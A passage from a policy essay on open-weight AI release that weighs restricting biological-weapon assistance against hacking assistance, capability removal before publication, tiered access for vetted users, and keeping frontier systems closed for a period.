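The argument about easy acts doesn't justify restricting every capable model, because it concerns only acts that could devastate civilization, and most uses of AI have nothing to do with those. Even companies with different interests agree on this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which keeps its best weights private, and Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone, both oppose such bans.

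The argument does support restricting a capability that could help many people carry out such an act, as long as they can't easily get the same help elsewhere and no adequate defence is in place. By that standard, the case for restricting help with biological weapons is much stronger than the case for restricting help with hacking, since a cyberattack alone is unlikely to devastate civilization. Yet most of the release decisions of 2026 were about hacking. There are good reasons to keep hacking tools from criminals, but they are the usual reasons for fighting crime. A society can tolerate some failures to stop ransomware, so it can weigh the harm against the benefits of openness.

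Restricting one capability works only if developers can separate it from the rest. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before publishing it. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can eliminate a model's risk. A skilled group might train the missing knowledge back in, and defenders lose a useful tool. A developer could reduce that loss by publishing the weaker version and offering the full one to vetted specialists. A vaccine laboratory would then have to prove its identity, but the rest of the public would hardly notice the difference.

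Selective restriction cannot protect against a danger that nobody has discovered yet. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, no developer would have thought to remove knowledge about sand. Developers would have to restrict original scientific research itself, which is among the most valuable things an AI system could do. Restricting it forever would give up enormous benefits, and falling costs would defeat the attempt anyway.

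Toner distinguishes between controlling a fixed level of capability and controlling the frontier, which suggests a more limited policy. Controlling a fixed level gets harder every year, but controlling the frontier is more realistic because the newest systems always need huge computing clusters that few organizations own. Developers could keep each new generation of research systems closed for a period while opening older ones. Meanwhile, the people with the strongest systems could search for dangerous discoveries before others could make them. This would help only if they did search, and could keep the method unpublished while warning the people who build defences.
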